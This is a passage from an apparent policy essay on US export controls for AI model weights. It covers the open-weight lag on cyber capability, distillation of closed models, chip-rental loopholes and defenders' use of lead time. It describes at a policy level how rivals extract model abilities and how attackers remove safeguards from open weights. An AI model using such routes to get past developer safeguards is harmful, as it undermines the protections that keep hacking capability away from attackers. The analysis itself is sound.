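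Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index and gives a longer lag for the same model. The two figures are closer than they look, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), reporting Epoch's result in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, counted back from that day. Mythos Preview appeared around six or seven months earlier. Counting from GLM-5.3's release instead would shorten the lag by nearly two months.

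A buyer who wanted Mythos Preview's weights for hacking in April, and couldn't get them, would have had a rough equivalent by about September. Judging by Kimi K3 in July, the same buyer might have expected a much longer wait. A single release shortened that wait, and an official deciding on an export license can't predict when the next such release will come.

### What distillation can transfer

A buyer who can't wait for someone else's model can try to copy one. In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves its answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to give the same answers. For each token in a saved answer, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives that token a higher probability. The quantity it tries to reduce is

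loss = −Σ log p(next token | question and answer so far)

where p is the student's probability for the token the teacher actually wrote, and the sum runs over every token in the saved answers. The student never receives the teacher's weights. It learns most about the kinds of question in the collection, and it may learn little about anything else.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives the best-known demonstration of copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8 percent. When DeepSeek trained the same base model through trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47 percent. But DeepSeek owned R1, could see all of its reasoning and could throw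 out bad answers. A rival copying a closed model often sees only a summary of the reasoning.

Gudibande and colleagues found imitation less effective in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained student models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up its confident style and human raters scored them well, but they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the examples didn't cover. Those students were much weaker than today's, so the result may no longer hold to the same degree.

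No public study seems to have measured how much of a leading 2026 model's ability a rival can get this way. Kimi K3's uneven results are a hint. It was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but far behind at building cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If American models refused most requests for such attacks, their answers would contain few examples to learn from. This is only a guess, and Moonshot might simply have put less effort into hacking.

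If the guess is right, distillation shortens the delay much more for an ordinary business than for a military hacking unit. The four-month copy in the illustration could be a good substitute for the original model if the user is a bank, but a poor one if the user is a spy agency.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. The hypothetical model trained on about 33 trillion tokens, roughly 2,000 times as many. Sixteen billion tokens are far too few to train a leading model from scratch, but plenty to teach new skills to a model that already works.

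The White House made a more specific charge on July 22, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*) and described the distillation as large-scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

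Because of the June shutdown, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. Even if the charge is true, Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stage of training, so most of K3's ability must have come from somewhere else. On Raschka's index, K3 matched a closed model from April and was still behind Fable 5.

Moonshot doesn't appear to have published a detailed rebuttal, and there is no sign that the government has carried out Bessent's threat to sanction the company. Johnson calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". American developers are in an awkward position on this because they trained their own models on other people's writing. Distillation can still break a developer's terms of service, however a court would rule on ownership.

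The two House chairs who investigated American companies' use of Chinese models go further than Kratsios. In their November report for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they say that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Luong (2026) gives more credit to openness in *Two Loops*, written for a commission that advises Congress. Luong argues that open weights and low prices attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Both explanations may be partly right, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

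Sanctions might not help much. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight hacking model so far. A control on weights also doesn't prevent distillation, which uses the model's answers rather than its weights. The Shanghai company can keep collecting those answers unless the developer notices and closes its accounts.

### Training a rival model on rented chips

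A buyer with enough money can also train its own model, though Chinese companies are short of the chips to do so. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Renting chips abroad reduced the shortage. A Chinese laboratory could, for example, train a model in a Malaysian data center and send the finished weights home over the network. The chips never entered China, so the older controls on shipments didn't stop this. It isn't clear how much the training of leading Chinese models has depended on rented chips.

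The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS said it wanted to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. A company now needs an export license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of the Shanghai company, but not an Emirati company with no such parent.

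The rule's threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 H100 chips reach that threshold. At the speed in the earlier example, those chips would need about 21 years to train the hypothetical model. Finishing in six months would take around 32,000 chips, or 42 data centers just under the limit. Splitting the job that way probably wouldn't avoid the rule legally. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centers together if they share resources and workloads over a network.

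Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", a threat that is serious only for companies that plan to buy more chips. BIS is taking comments until January, so it may still change the threshold.

The rule should slow independent training by Chinese companies, though it's too new for anyone to have measured the effect. They can still use Chinese or smuggled chips, and they can still distill. Training a trillion-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of answers from another developer's model takes about 10^23 operations, which 760 chips could do in under four days. In this example, the rule blocks independent training, which would take 21 years, but doesn't block distillation. The developer would need a good open-weight model to start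 from, but Moonshot and Z.ai release theirs for free.

Theft is another possible substitute, and it may deliver the weights sooner than any of these routes. If it does, the refusal causes almost no delay.

### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Network defenders can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived.

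This is the best evidence that a few months can matter. It comes from a company that benefits when people see open-weight rivals as dangerous, but others have reported large numbers too. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, writes that the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs in a single release with Mythos Preview's help, though he reaches the opposite conclusion about controls.

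He points out that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6 percent. The projects' maintainers are short of time, and restricting a model doesn't give them more help. He accepts that an export control can buy "friction and time, which is worth something", but he thinks the June order took useful tools away from defenders.

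Software stays vulnerable until users receive the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, an Epoch AI experiment, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use the delay from a control on weights to write patches also have to get them onto people's machines, because published fixes may show attackers what to target.

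Attackers don't always need the best model. The House chairs describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, so withholding the newest American weights would not have prevented the breaches.

October also brought a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October". It led Nathan Lambert, who has long supported open models, to ask in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had underestimated the danger. He thinks more people and money are now going into patching the internet, and sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign of "the system working". A flood of disclosures is ambiguous evidence of danger, since disclosures also rise when defenders find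 and report more flaws.

On balance the head start seems worth having, but most of it came from Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview. If the company had sold the model to everyone through an API, an export control on the weights would have kept attackers from removing the model's safeguards altogether, but not from trying to get around them. A government that refuses a transfer to give defenders time also has to make sure that the defenders have the model.

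### Military buyers

How much a delay hurts a military rival depends on what the rival wants to do with the model. An intelligence service can put a new model to work within days, so four months without it could mean four months of reading captured documents more slowly or finding fewer ways into foreign networks. The same delay would barely affect a weapons program that takes ten years. Even a few weeks could matter in a crisis, but the crisis may not come when the lead is largest.

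China's armed forces also have domestic suppliers. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems in areas such as coding and agentic work, and notes that they release open weights. So if the United States refuses it a model, the Chinese military uses a somewhat older or weaker one that it can inspect and modify freely.

The case for taking short delays seriously is strongest for a model that could do much of the research needed to build its successor. Whoever got its weights would also get help building the next model, so a transfer today would bring every later substitute closer. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats the open-weight rival's arrival date as fixed, when the transfer itself might bring that date forward. A four-month delay could therefore become a longer lead, though it's hard to say when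 models will be good enough for that to happen.

### Customers who go elsewhere

The benefit of delay has to be weighed against lost business. Suppose a Brazilian bank asks for a copy of the hypothetical model, BIS refuses, and the bank signs a three-year contract with a Chinese supplier. The refusal delayed the bank by four months and cost the American developer three years of sales. The delay benefited no one if the bank was unlikely to misuse the model or pass it on.

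In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best open-weight alternative scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Developers had made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The article acknowledges that downloads aren't sales, but developers who switched from Qwen would have to redo the work they put into their modified versions.

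The article accepts that export controls can delay a competitor and "complicate an adversary's path to the frontier", but objects that they do nothing to make other countries want American technology. It argues that the country whose models others build on will gain lasting influence over standards and security.

The House chairs fear dependence on Chinese models and compare it to dependence on Huawei. So many American networks installed cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. But the chairs' own evidence weakens the claim that export controls drive customers away. Airbnb and DoorDash could use any American model available, and they still adopted Chinese ones, partly to save money. Many foreign customers would probably have chosen Chinese models for their price too, with or without a control on weights.

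Relying on Chinese suppliers also carries risks. The chairs note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If the Chinese government also limits access from abroad, a foreign government that turned to China after the June 2026 shutdown could end up depending on another government that might cut it off.

For now, a control on weights alone probably costs American developers little, because they sell few copies of their leading models and could keep selling access. The cost would rise if more foreign banks and ministries insisted on holding their own copy, because they could buy from suppliers such as Mistral, which already offers models that customers can run on their own machines.
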